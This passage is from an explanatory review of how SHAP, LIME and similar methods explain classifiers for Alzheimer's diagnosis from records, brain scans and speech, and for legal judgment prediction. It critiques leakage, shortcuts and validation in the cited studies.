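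Software chose the best type of classifier for each task. Each person's visits all went into the same set, either training or test. The most accurate model, which separated normal cognition from Alzheimer's at the current visit, was right 98.6% of the time. The corresponding model for the four-year prediction was right 92.6% of the time.

They then compared the SHAP rankings of each diagnostic model with those of the matching prognostic model. Their abstract reports rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.94, but their detailed results range from 0.39 to 0.91. Every shared input pushed the prediction in the same direction in both models, and seven to ten of the top ten inputs were the same.

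Much of this agreement was to be expected. Each model had eight clinical inputs, four of them CDR ratings (memory, orientation, judgement and community affairs) and four from a questionnaire about daily activities such as paying bills. The other inputs were mostly administrative codes. If the eight clinical inputs rank in the top ten in both models, the lists share at least eight entries whatever else the models have learned. A worse memory rating should also raise the probability of Alzheimer's both today and in four years' time.

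The agreement also depends on the measure of importance. Guillén and Frias-Martinez also computed permutation importance, the drop in a model's performance after shuffling one input's values among the patients. The figures below are rank correlations between the diagnostic and prognostic models.

| Groups the models separate | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and Alzheimer's | 0.91 | −0.26 |
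| Normal and mild impairment | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Mild impairment and Alzheimer's | 0.87 | −0.60 |
| All three groups | 0.61 | 0.93 |

In the case where the two rankings agreed most under SHAP, they were partly reversed under permutation importance. The correlations cover only inputs that both models share, and a correlation of exactly 1.00 suggests that some of them are based on very few inputs. Still, a clinician who saw the SHAP chart and one who saw the permutation importance chart would have drawn opposite conclusions about consistency.

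Guillén and Frias-Martinez make a reasonable case for their approach. Most earlier studies show a single SHAP plot and comment on it, whereas theirs gives numbers that others can check. They argue that clinicians will trust a model more easily if it relies on the same signs for diagnosis and prognosis. They accept that the prognostic models mainly use a person's current impairment, but say this reflects the course of the disease, in which current impairment predicts future impairment.

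The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is a fair input for prognosis, because a rating from today can reveal today's diagnosis but not one that a clinician makes four years later. But the task is still easy if the data include people who already had Alzheimer's at the first visit, because very few of them will recover. Predicting which healthy people will decline would be a harder and more useful test.

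They also concede that one group of inputs, which records the version of the form used at a visit, reflects administration rather than disease. They write that its stable scores show consistent data collection and not necessarily clinical relevance. The same reasoning applies to the inputs they call genetic, which made up 14% to 35% of the total SHAP weight. They say some of these record only whether a person's genetic data are available from a research consortium. The values, such as "adc 7" and "ng00022", look like names of batches and archived datasets, not gene variants.

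Such codes can predict a diagnosis if the consortium considered people's condition when choosing whose DNA to analyse. SHAP would then correctly give the codes weight, and they might rank similarly in every model. A reader who took the label "genetic" literally would conclude that genes explain up to a third of the prediction, although the models may have received no genotype data.

Such consistency is good evidence that the models rely on similar inputs, but it can't show whether those inputs are signs of the disease, ratings that helped to define the label, or traces of how the researchers collected the data.

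### LIME on brain scans

With scans, the network works directly from the image rather than from a list of inputs researchers chose, so there is no CDR column to leak the answer. In one study from the review, Duamwan and Bird trained a network on ADNI scans, reached 94.96% accuracy and used LIME to show doctors which parts of each scan had counted towards the prediction.

LIME scores the superpixels in a scan slice, as in any other picture, and highlights the highest-scoring ones. A reader then checks whether these fall on regions that Alzheimer's is known to damage, especially the hippocampus. Hippocampal shrinkage is the best-established sign of the disease on MRI, according to Taiyeb Khosroshahi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer’s Disease*.

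A highlighted patch shows only which part of the scan influenced the network's prediction. If the patch covers the hippocampus, the network may have responded to the region's size, its brightness or blur from the patient moving. A patch can also contain parts of both the hippocampus and a neighbouring region.

The brain's symmetry can also cause LIME to understate the importance of a region that has shrunk on both sides. For example, if the network can detect dementia from either shrunken hippocampus alone, covering just one doesn't change its prediction.

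In *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) examined how more than 300 brain-imaging studies used explanation methods. They report that the field has no agreed way to validate explanations produced after a model is trained.

### The same patient in training and test sets

A network can classify brain scans accurately by recognising individual patients. Volunteers in ADNI return for repeated scans, and brains differ enough for a network to learn to tell them apart. If one of a person's scans is in the training set with the label "Alzheimer's", the network can label their next scan correctly without having learned anything about the disease.

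If researchers split scans at random, nearly every test scan can come from a patient who also has scans in the training set. The Alzheimer's group in the study by Tinauer and colleagues contains 990 scans of 159 patients, or about six each. With a random 70% of those scans in the training set, the chance that a test scan comes from a patient with no training scans is about 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, because the patient's other five scans would all have to fall outside the training set too.

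Tinauer and colleagues avoided patient overlap by keeping all of a person's scans in the same set, and their best networks were about 82% accurate. Two scan studies in the review report 94.96% and 99.9%. The studies used different networks, images and diagnostic groups, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of overlap. But very high figures deserve suspicion unless the researchers say they split the data by person. They can't do this with some Kaggle collections, because the images have no patient identifiers.

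Tables of clinical records have the same problem. Bogdanovic and colleagues report 12,741 subjects in their ADNI data, but Hashmi found only 1,641 people with a first visit and a diagnosis in the same database. The 12,741 rows are almost certainly repeated visits by fewer than 2,000 people.

Each row gives the person's age and diagnosis at their first visit, so both are the same on all of that person's rows. If the researchers split the rows at random, a model could learn that a person aged 74.3 with 16 years of education belongs to a certain group, then use that to classify the same person's rows in the test set. Part of a high SHAP score for age would then come from its use in identifying individual people.

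LIME is unlikely to reveal that a network is recognising individual patients from their scans. The network does so from real features of the brain, so the highlighted patches will fall on real anatomy and may look sensible. Researchers have to look for the fault in how they divided the data.

### Skull-stripping

Before training a network on brain scans, researchers often use software to remove the skull, eyes and scalp, leaving the brain on a black background. Tinauer and colleagues tested whether this step, called skull-stripping, changes what a network learns.

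They matched the 990 Alzheimer's scans with 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They made eight versions of every scan, with and without the skull, in the original shades of grey and in pure black and white at three brightness thresholds. The black-and-white versions keep shapes but remove tissue texture. For each version, they trained the same type of network up to 30 times, using ten different splits of the data.

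| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, and then reducing the stripped scans to silhouettes barely lowered it. So the networks did not need the contrast between grey and white matter, which also changes in Alzheimer's. Heatmaps from another explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, showed that networks trained on stripped scans relied heavily on the outline of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping creates a shortcut, because the networks pick up an edge that the software introduced.

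The experiment gives good evidence that shape was enough for this level of accuracy, but weaker evidence that the shape was an artefact. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline and inner spaces carry real information about the disease. Removing the skull may help simply because it removes irrelevant detail. The high-threshold silhouettes support this explanation, since they reached 78% accuracy without skull-stripping.

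However, software had already warped every brain to fit a standard template, which removed some of the natural differences in shape. The remaining outline of each brain partly reflects how well the warping and skull stripping worked, and both may work less well on a shrunken brain.

If LIME highlights a patch on the edge of the brain, the network may have detected shrinkage of the cortex, or an error made by the software that stripped the skull from the scan. A radiologist could reasonably assume shrinkage and find the explanation plausible in either case. A better test would be to strip the same scans with a different program. The network's accuracy should fall if it had learned the first program's errors, whereas real shrinkage would still be visible.

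## Dementia detection from speech

Recording someone's speech is far cheaper than scanning their brain, and dementia often changes how people talk. Patients may pause more, or say "it" and "thing" when they can't find a noun. Most studies look for these changes in short descriptions of the same drawing.

### From a picture to an explanation

The Cookie Theft picture is a drawing from a standard test for language disorders. In it, a boy on a stool reaches for a cookie jar while a woman dries dishes beside an overflowing sink. An interviewer asks the participant to describe what is going on, and the description usually takes one to three minutes.

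In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) released recordings of 156 people for a public competition, the ADReSS Challenge. Half of the speakers had Alzheimer's and half were controls matched for age and gender. The organisers kept 48 speakers out of the training data for testing, so a classifier can't score well by recognising individual voices.

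A recording typically goes through five steps:

1. Software removes background noise and evens out the volume.
2. A person or a speech-recognition program transcribes the words.
3. Software calculates features, such as average word length, the share of pronouns and the length of pauses. Some classifiers use the transcript itself instead.
4. The classifier returns a probability of Alzheimer's.
5. SHAP scores the features, or LIME scores the words.

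LIME and SHAP explain only the step from the classifier's input to its output. If noise removal distorts a voice or the transcript contains a wrong word, a reader of a LIME or SHAP chart will mistake the error for something the patient did.

In Luz and colleagues' own tests, simple classifiers were 62.5% accurate with features of the sound and 75% with features from hand-typed transcripts. Features of words are also easier to explain. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a doctor can listen for pauses or vague pronouns. But a high score for "MFCC coefficient 7", a number that summarises part of a sound's frequency pattern, doesn't correspond to anything a doctor can hear.

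### LIME on transcripts

In *Explainable Identification of Dementia from Transcripts using Transformer Networks*, Ilias and Askounis (2021) compared several language models on the ADReSS transcripts. BERT performed best, with an accuracy of 87.5%. They then explained its predictions using LIME, with 5,000 altered copies of each transcript. According to Vimbi and colleagues, the words LIME highlighted suggested that patients often used personal pronouns, interjections, adverbs, past-tense verbs and "and" at the start of an utterance.

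This claim is about how often patients use certain words, whereas LIME's scores only concern the classifier's output. Ilias and Askounis also compared the two groups' language directly, using word counts and correlations, and found significant differences. That comparison is better evidence about patients than the coloured transcripts.

The finding about "and" shows how much interpretation goes into reading a LIME chart. By default, LIME gives every "and" in a text the same score, including the one in "the boy and the girl". Unless the researchers changed this setting, the score can't show that the word's position mattered. LIME doesn't score grammatical classes either, so someone has to notice across many transcripts that the highlighted words include many adverbs.

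The accuracy of these classifiers is also uncertain. *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) reports that BERT classified only 36 of the same 48 test speakers (75%) correctly. The gap between 75% and 87.5% is just six people. Small differences in training may account for this gap, but they could also change which words a classifier relies on, and so which words LIME highlights.

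### How a transcription error becomes an explanation

A speech-recognition program might transcribe a patient's "the sink is running over" as "the thing is running over". If the classifier has learned to associate "thing" with Alzheimer's, its output rises and LIME highlights "thing". The explanation is faithful because the classifier did respond to that word, and plausible because vague nouns are a known sign of the disease, even though the patient named the sink correctly.

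Errors of this kind may be common. In their review, Shankar and colleagues found only three studies that reported how often their programs got words wrong, and the rates were between 31% and 34%. The errors may also not be random. If a program makes more mistakes with quiet or halting speech, those mistakes could help a classifier identify patients.

Shankar and colleagues' review includes a 2024 study by Heitz and colleagues that compared manual and automatic transcripts of the ADReSS recordings. The figures below are the probabilities that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control.

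| Classifier | Manual transcripts | Automatic transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.899 | 0.837 |
| Random forest | 0.888 | 0.865 |

The drop is small for the random forest, but its features didn't all hold up equally well. Heitz and colleagues explained it with SHAP and also measured the stability of each feature. Average word length and a measure of vocabulary diversity were the most stable. The least stable was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a readability formula:

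$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Speech has no punctuation, so the number of sentences in a transcript depends on where the transcriber puts the full stops. For example, a description of 60 words and 72 syllables has a grade level of 2.5 if it is typed as six sentences. If the same words are typed as two sentences, the grade level is 10.3. A SHAP score for grade level could therefore reflect the transcriber's habits.

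Average word length avoids this problem, and it also stood out in an earlier analysis of the ADReSS data. *To BERT or Not To BERT* (2020) reports averages of 3.57 letters for patients and 3.78 for controls. Over 100 words, the difference is 21 letters, about the same as replacing four seven-letter nouns with "it". This fits the idea that patients lose nouns, but a bar labelled "average word length" doesn't show which words were shorter.

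### The interviewer's words

In *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, Samanta (2026) transcribed 166 recordings from ADReSSo, a larger successor to ADReSS, with two versions of the speech-recognition program Whisper and trained two simple classifiers on the words. The larger version of Whisper raised average accuracy from 75% to 78% for one classifier and from 74% to 79% for the other. Samanta calls these gains statistically significant, but the tests treat 25 overlapping splits of the same recordings as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

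One of the classifiers was a logistic regression, whose coefficients show directly which words count towards each diagnosis. Words such as "window", "sink" and "overflowing" counted towards a healthy diagnosis. The strongest indicators of Alzheimer's in the model included "going", "okay", "happening", "tell" and "picture", and the two-word phrases "going picture" and "tell going". Samanta reads these as signs of vagueness and hesitation, and argues that their agreement with clinical observations gives the model "face validity".

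The two-word phrases "tell going" and "going picture" may instead come from the interviewer's speech. Interviewers usually introduce the Cookie Theft picture with an instruction like "Tell me everything you see going on in this picture". Samanta removed common words before training, which would reduce that sentence to "tell going picture". A description of the drawing is unlikely to produce "tell going", and Samanta doesn't mention removing the interviewer's speech.

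The interviewer's words could still help to predict the diagnosis. If a patient says little, the instruction makes up a larger share of the transcript. Interviewers may also prompt a struggling speaker more often, and the classifier's predictions would then reflect the interviewer's impression of the patient, much as those of classifiers that used the Clinical Dementia Rating reflected the clinician's. LIME or SHAP would highlight the interviewer's words in either case, and a clinician could easily mistake them for the patient's vague speech. Other words on the list, such as "chair" and "spilled", probably come from the participants.

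Researchers can rule this problem out by using only the participant's words, as *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* does. They could also train a classifier on the interviewer's words alone to see how well it predicts the diagnosis.

### What the 2025 review found

Shankar and colleagues searched six databases and found 2,077 records, but only 13 studies met their criteria. Seven of these used SHAP and two used LIME. The samples ranged from 42 to 758 people, with a median of 162.

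Three studies measured whether their explanations stayed the same when they trained the classifier on different parts of the data. The correlations were between 0.65 and 0.82, which Shankar and colleagues call moderate. If these are rank correlations, the feature rankings could still have changed a lot. With ten features, the correlation is 0.82 if the top feature drops to sixth place and the others keep their order, and 0.66 if it drops to eighth. The two studies that used LIME also got inconsistent explanations for similar patients, as one would expect from LIME's sampling.

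Only one study tested faithfulness. Shankar and colleagues put the number of studies that formally evaluated their explanations at five in one passage of their review and four in another, but by either count most studies did not. They also judge that 12 of the 13 failed to involve clinicians, patients or other users in designing or evaluating the system, although they count three in which experts reviewed the explanations.

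### Is the agreement between studies independent?

Shankar and colleagues place more confidence in the speech markers than in any single explanation. The studies used different classifiers and explanation methods but repeatedly identified longer pauses, slower speech, less varied vocabulary and more pronouns. Shankar and colleagues argue that the recurrence of the linguistic markers in nine studies suggests "genuine biomarkers rather than dataset artifacts".

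Much of this agreement comes from recordings of the same speakers. Six of the 13 studies used ADReSS or ADReSSo, and most of these analysed the same 156 speakers. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this and say they gave more weight to independent data, but they also list ADReSS and DementiaBank, an online archive of recordings, as examples of diverse datasets. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, explain that ADReSS and ADReSSo both come from DementiaBank's Pitt Corpus, which has 552 recordings of the Cookie Theft task. Going by the datasets listed in the review, nine of the 13 studies used recordings from this source.

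The repeated ADReSS results show that the markers don't depend on one choice of classifier or explanation method, but the results can't rule out a peculiarity of the 156 people in the sample. If a marker had no real connection with dementia, the difference between patients and controls would go in the same direction in six separate samples only about once in 32 times, but it would do so almost every time in six analyses of one sample. The groups may also have differed in education, which Luz and colleagues don't mention, although they matched the groups for age and gender. If the controls had spent longer in school, every study of these recordings could find that they used a richer vocabulary.

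Evidence from other speakers makes it less likely that a quirk is the whole explanation. Four studies in the review used only their own recordings, and a fifth added a new group of 758 people to ADReSS. Outside the review, *Changes in Pronoun Use a Decade before Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Dementia* analysed long interviews with Germans about their lives. Six of the 12 participants later received a diagnosis of Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment. The other six stayed healthy and resembled them in age, gender, education and regional dialect. The sample is tiny, but the study used a different language and no picture, and it controlled for education.

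*Automated free speech analysis reveals distinct markers of Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia* uses recordings of 96 people describing a day in their lives, a third of them with Alzheimer's and a third with frontotemporal dementia. Its hypotheses included that people with Alzheimer's would use fewer nouns and favour common words, but that people with frontotemporal dementia would not. A classifier trained only on Alzheimer's patients and healthy people can't show whether a marker is specific to Alzheimer's, so comparisons between diseases are needed.

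The markers also make clinical sense. Long pauses fit patients' difficulty finding words, and frequent pronouns fit what clinicians call "empty speech", so the markers are probably real. However, the best evidence for this comes from comparing how patients and healthy people speak. The SHAP charts mainly show that certain classifiers use the difference.

It is much less clear whether the markers allow early detection. In the ADReSS training data, patients averaged 17.0 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and controls averaged 29.1, so most of the patients already had obvious dementia. Only about 6% of the participants across the 13 studies had mild cognitive impairment. One study in the review, by Han and colleagues, tried to detect this earlier stage. Their classifier found 4% of cases before they used a language model to generate altered examples, and 42% afterward.

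Sun and colleagues tested how well classifiers trained on sound carry over to new speakers, using a separate set of 56 recordings called the Lu corpus. The best classifier was trained on the original, noisy Pitt recordings and had an F1 score of 0.74, averaged over patients and controls. Training on a noise-reduced version of the same recordings gave worse results, so the size of the dataset can't explain the difference. The classifiers may have learned patterns in the cleaned-up sound that don't hold for ordinary recordings. Sun and colleagues didn't examine explanations, but a high SHAP score for a voice feature could also come from such a pattern.

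### What clinicians thought of the explanations

Clinicians rarely evaluate these explanations. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies that applied neural networks to recordings of patients with various conditions. Most of the studies interpreted the explanations informally, and none tested them with their intended users.

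Ntampakis, Diamantaras and colleagues, in *NeuroXVocal*, asked medical experts to rate their explanations, which a language model wrote. Their classifier was 95.8% accurate on 71 test recordings from ADReSSo, which means three errors. Each expert rated the explanations for 20 people, half of them patients, on ten scales from 1 to 5. The average was 3.96 for clarity, 3.85 for the relevance of the markers and 3.70 for usefulness in diagnosis. It was 2.38 for how misleading the explanations might be, where 1 is best. Ntampakis and colleagues take this to mean "minimal risk of misinterpretation", which is a generous reading because the score is more than a third of the way from best to worst.

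These ratings measure plausibility. The language model received the predicted diagnosis, the speech features, the transcript and passages from ten research papers, and wrote a justification. It had no information about how the classifier used the features, so it could cite long pauses even if the classifier had ignored them.

The paper credits a co-author's team with the evaluation but doesn't give the number of raters. It also doesn't report separate ratings for correct and incorrect predictions, so it is unclear whether the experts would have found explanations of wrong diagnoses less convincing.

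## Legal decision prediction

Some dementia classifiers scored well because their input included a clinician's rating that already revealed the diagnosis. Classifiers of court decisions often have a similar advantage, because their input text comes from the judgment itself.

### The task and four collections of cases

Legal judgment prediction means predicting the result of a case from a written description of it. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the task to the 1950s, when researchers fitted formulas to US Supreme Court cases on the right to a lawyer. They had 26 factual elements, but only 14 cases to fit the formulas and 14 to test them.

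The survey lists 31 modern datasets in six languages. Depending on the dataset, a classifier predicts which law applies, what the charge is, how long the prison term will be, or whether the court grants a request. Four collections show how much the task varies:

| Court | Cases | Text the classifier reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 11,000 | Paragraphs of facts | Which of ten human-rights articles apply |
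| Supreme Court of India | 7,593 | The judgment, minus direct statements of the decision | Whether the appeal succeeded |
| Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland | 85,000 | The facts section of the judgment | Whether the appeal succeeded |
| Federal Supreme Court of Brazil | 29,743 | The whole decision, minus references to precedents | Which binding precedent the decision cites |

The Brazilian classifier finds decisions that deal with the same issue as a binding precedent, and does not predict who wins. A binding precedent is a short rule that the Supreme Court publishes and lower courts have to follow.

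Accuracy also means different things in different collections. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than three-quarters of the Swiss appeals were dismissed, so a program that always answered "dismissed" would be right more than 75% of the time.

Even a description that contains only facts is influenced by the court. Cui and colleagues define the facts of a case as those the judge summarises from the evidence, and someone deciding whether to go to court doesn't have that summary. A judge who already knows the outcome may leave out details that turned out not to matter, or describe a witness in a way that hints at the result.

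### Forecasting a decision or recognising one

Rawal and colleagues give an Indian example whose text contains much more than hints. In 1949, a leather company paid a retiring director, J. H. Philips, 40,000 rupees and tried to deduct the payment from its taxable income. The tax authorities refused, the Madras High Court agreed, and the company appealed to the Supreme Court. A classifier correctly predicted that the appeal would fail.

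The text of the case includes the Supreme Court's own conclusion. In paragraph 6, the court writes that the payment "does not fall within the provisions" of the section on deductions, and it ends paragraph 7 by saying that the amount isn't deductible. Law students marked both paragraphs as among the reasons for the decision.

A classifier could classify this case correctly by recognising that the court had ruled against the company. An explanation that highlighted paragraphs 6 and 7 would then be faithful, and lawyers would find it plausible. But it would not have helped the company decide whether to appeal, because the court had not yet written those paragraphs.

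To forecast the decision, a classifier would have to use documents written before it, such as the company's petition, the tax officer's order and the High Court's judgment. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride make this point in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023). They surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions.

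Recognising a decision is useful for tasks such as sorting an archive or finding similar cases, but the explanations then mostly describe how courts word their judgments.

This problem affects the SHAP charts that Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues present in *Node Classification with Integrated Reject Option* (2024). They built a classifier for Indian appeals that can withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. Its accuracy was about 80% when it made predictions for nearly every case, and 87% when it made them for only two-thirds. They then applied SHAP to the last 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of two judgments.

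In one of the judgments, the Supreme Court acquitted a man who had been convicted of stealing a gold chain. The classifier predicted the outcome correctly and with high confidence. SHAP highlighted a sentence in which the court calls it "inconceivable" that the owner wouldn't have noticed her loss, and another about the 16-day delay before anyone reported the theft. A passage about the trial court's reasons for convicting him counted against the prediction.

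A lawyer would probably choose the same sentences, but they are the Supreme Court's assessment of the evidence, written to justify the acquittal. In the extract, the court also says it finds it difficult to uphold the lower courts' view. Removing the formal statement of the decision leaves sentences like this in place.

The other judgment concerned an employee who said he had inspected 20 boxes of goods but had opened only five or six. The classifier predicted the wrong outcome, with low confidence, even though the court called the employee's evidence "patently unreliable". SHAP showed that several sentences of this kind raised the score for the correct outcome, but the rest outweighed them.

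Two examples can't show how often the highlights make sense, and Bhaskar and colleagues didn't measure agreement with lawyers. Their classifier also uses the citations between cases, which don't appear in a chart of highlighted text.

### Rule of Thumb and the passages that law students marked

Rawal and colleagues compared several explanation methods on 101 Indian appeals, including their own, Rule of Thumb. Unlike LIME and SHAP, Rule of Thumb needs no altered copies. It uses only the outputs that the classifier has already given for real texts, and works as follows:

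1. Collect the classifier's outputs for a set of cases.
2. Hide a random selection of the inputs in each case.
3. Fit a formula that guesses the classifier's output from the inputs that are still visible.
4. Repeat with different inputs hidden, so that the formula works reasonably well with any selection.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the formula is

$$C(x) \approx \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

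Here $C(x)$ is the classifier's output for case $x$, $J$ is the set of visible inputs, and $G$ is a constant that gives the best guess when every input is hidden. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The score for input $j$, $f_j(x_j)$, is how far knowing that input should shift the guess. For text, $f_j$ is the same function for every token, applied to the numerical code that the classifier gives that token.

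The method is fast because it fits this formula once for the whole collection. On an ordinary computer, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation, or about 37 hours for all 101 appeals.

Rawal and colleagues then checked how well each method's scores agreed with the passages law students marked. The figures below are roughly the chance that a marked passage ranks above an unmarked one, with longer passages counting for more. The Integrated Gradients method uses the classifier's internal workings.

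| Method | Agreement with marked passages |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

Rawal and colleagues point out that these figures measure agreement with law students and don't necessarily show which explanations are better. Rule of Thumb's lead over SHAP is also small, given only 101 cases.

How the methods work may explain much of the ranking. By default, LIME gives every occurrence of a word the same score, so "gratuity" counts equally in the background facts and in the court's conclusion. This makes it hard to tell one passage from another. The partition explainer, the version of SHAP used here, first divides credit between long stretches of text, which suits a test that scores whole passages. Rule of Thumb used 401 other judgments to learn which wording goes with each outcome, so it is likely to pick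 out concluding language.

The comparison's only baseline is random scoring. A stronger baseline would give higher scores to passages nearer the end of the judgment. If the students often marked the closing paragraphs, as they did in the tax appeal, this baseline might do well without using the classifier.

The researchers also left out every case the classifier got wrong. This was reasonable, because the students had explained the court's decision, not the classifier's mistake. But it means the test can't show which method would help when a classifier is wrong, which is when an auditor most needs an explanation.

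### Words that predict the label

LIME found cues in the Brazilian study that have nothing to do with the law. In *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2025), Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues investigated why some binding precedents hadn't reduced the number of similar cases reaching the court. They trained classifiers on decisions that cite a precedent, with the citations removed, to find related decisions that don't cite it, including ones made before the precedent existed.

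One of their classifiers was Longformer, a language model for long documents. For each decision, they used LIME to find the five words that counted most towards the precedent, then listed the words that came up most often. Each percentage is the share of decisions in which that word was among the five.

| Precedent | Most frequent words |
|---|---|
| 11, on the use of handcuffs | handcuffs (66.1%), handcuffed (22.3%), handcuffed, plural (4.6%), procedural ruling (4.0%), complaint (1.9%) |
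| 26, on moving prisoners to less strict conditions | criminological (44.5%), regime (36.2%), SP (19.4%), examination (15.4%), general (11.3%) |
| 37, on raising public servants' salaries | equality (32.7%), salaries (13.2%), 2015 (9.0%), judiciary (8.6%), to increase (8.5%) |

Most of these words come from the precedents or their subject matter, but "SP" is the abbreviation for the state of São Paulo, where Tinarrage and colleagues say much of the dispute over Precedent 26 takes place. They link "2015" to a wave of claims by temporary teachers that year, and treat both terms as evidence that LIME has found something relevant.

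This is reasonable as history, but neither word is part of the rule. A prisoner in another state has the same claim under Precedent 26.

The classifier's use of the year 2015 as a cue is a more practical problem. The court published Precedent 37 in October 2014, and the researchers wanted to find earlier decisions on the same subject. Those decisions would rarely mention 2015, so the classifier would lack that cue for the documents it was meant to find.

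The accuracy figures couldn't show this because the test decisions were a random sample from the same collection as the training decisions. Tinarrage and colleagues tried six methods, and Longformer had the highest F1 score for Precedent 37, at 97.2 out of 100. They say they removed dates before training, but they prepared the text for Longformer differently, and LIME shows that at least one year was left in. LIME was useful here for the same reason as when it exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting".

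The researchers could also read the weights of three simpler classifiers directly. Nearly all of the most important words came from the precedents or were closely related to them. However, the researchers listed only words that ranked highly in all three classifiers, so the list could omit an odd cue that only one of them used. The best of the three matched or beat Longformer on four of the five precedents.

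In *Contrast Is All You Need*, Kilic, Bex and Gatt (2023) used LIME on a related task, sorting contract clauses into types. They compared two ways of training the language model LegalBERT. The standard method used 9,756 example clauses, while SetFit used 800 and trained the model to tell whether pairs of clauses were of the same type.

LIME gave positive scores to words like "shares", "dividend" and "stock" for clauses about adjustments, and to words like "power", "execute" and "binding" for clauses about authority. Some common words with little meaning of their own also got positive scores, while others, including "shall", "without" and "which", counted against a label. Kilic and colleagues report that SetFit gave more weight to legally informative words and conclude that it seems to base its decisions on them "more confidently".

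The accuracy of the two models gives a reason to doubt that this is a good sign:

| Type of clause | Standard training, F1 | SetFit, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Authority | 0.51 | 0.29 |

SetFit gave more weight to sensible words for both types of clause, but it was much worse at identifying authority clauses. The word "authority" probably appears in many clauses that aren't mainly about authority. An explanation can therefore list sensible words even when the classifier performs badly.

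The LIME scores may also be very noisy. Kilic and colleagues set the size of LIME's neighbourhood to 25, which in the standard software means 25 altered copies of the clause instead of the default 5,000. For a clause with 100 distinct words, LIME would then have to estimate 100 scores from 25 copies. The researchers judged the words by intuition and planned to have legal experts assess them later.

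### Distracting cues and the name of the lower court

A word can correlate strongly with a court's decisions without being legally relevant. Santosh and colleagues describe their 2022 research on the European Court of Human Rights, in which they identified such "distractor" words. They then trained classifiers to rely less on these words, so that the explanations would agree better with passages chosen by legal experts.

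Their Swiss study tests whether one possible distraction, the name of the lower court, affects the classifier's prediction. The facts section usually names the court whose decision is under appeal. The researchers replaced that name with the names of other courts, left everything else unchanged, and ran the classifier again. They made about 1,100 of these swaps across German, French and Italian.

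The name averages seven words in a text of about 350, but changing it usually moved the classifier's confidence by a few percentage points. For a model trained on all three languages together, 4.9% of the swaps in Italian cases changed a predicted success into a dismissal, and 4.2% did the reverse. Swaps reversed fewer predictions in other models, sometimes well under 1%.

The lower court's name may be a useful predictor, since some courts probably make more mistakes or handle harder cases. Some swaps of the name may also have produced unlikely texts, such as a criminal case from a court that hears only tax disputes. But a judge couldn't dismiss an appeal for coming from a particular court, and a client should know if the predicted outcome depends on the court's name.

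Santosh and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers relied on the same facts as experts. In 108 cases, two law students and a lawyer marked the sentences that supported or opposed the outcome. The researchers then deleted one to four sentences at a time and used the change in the classifier's confidence to label the deleted text as supporting, opposing or neutral. This method is simpler than LIME or SHAP because it doesn't combine many deletions into one score.

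The results were poor. For supporting sentences, the single-language models had F1 scores of 15 out of 100 in German and 40 in French. Labelling each sentence "supports" or "opposes" by coin toss would have scored about 16 and 44. The model trained on all three languages scored 27 and 49.

Santosh and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely on the wrong factors, but the scoring rule may partly explain this result. It counts a sentence as neutral only if deleting it leaves the classifier's confidence exactly the same, which will rarely happen. Most of the tested sentences were neutral, so the rule put many of them in the wrong group regardless of what the classifier had learned. Scores for French were probably higher mainly because supporting sentences made up a much larger share of the French tests.

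The court-name test avoids this problem because it doesn't require experts to judge every sentence, and anyone can understand what it means for a prediction to flip.

### Fairness and explanations can change separately

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested whether better explanations are a sign of a fairer model. They trained LegalBERT to predict which articles applied in the human-rights cases, then trained it again with a penalty intended to reduce stereotypes.

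The penalty is based on a social psychology theory that people judge groups by warmth and competence. It uses 38 pairs of opposite words for these qualities and pushes the model's numerical representations of the words in each pair further apart. El Kacemi and colleagues trained each version five times, with different random seeds.

They measured fairness by comparing how often the model predicted a violation for different groups of cases. A case counted as involving an ethnic minority if it contained words such as "Roma", "Kurdish" or "refugee". This is a rough measure, especially for gender, because 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained a gendered keyword.

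They also tested sufficiency (lower is better) by masking all words except those with the highest SHAP scores. The figures are averages over the five seeds.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap between gender groups | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap between ethnic groups | 0.119 | 0.117 |
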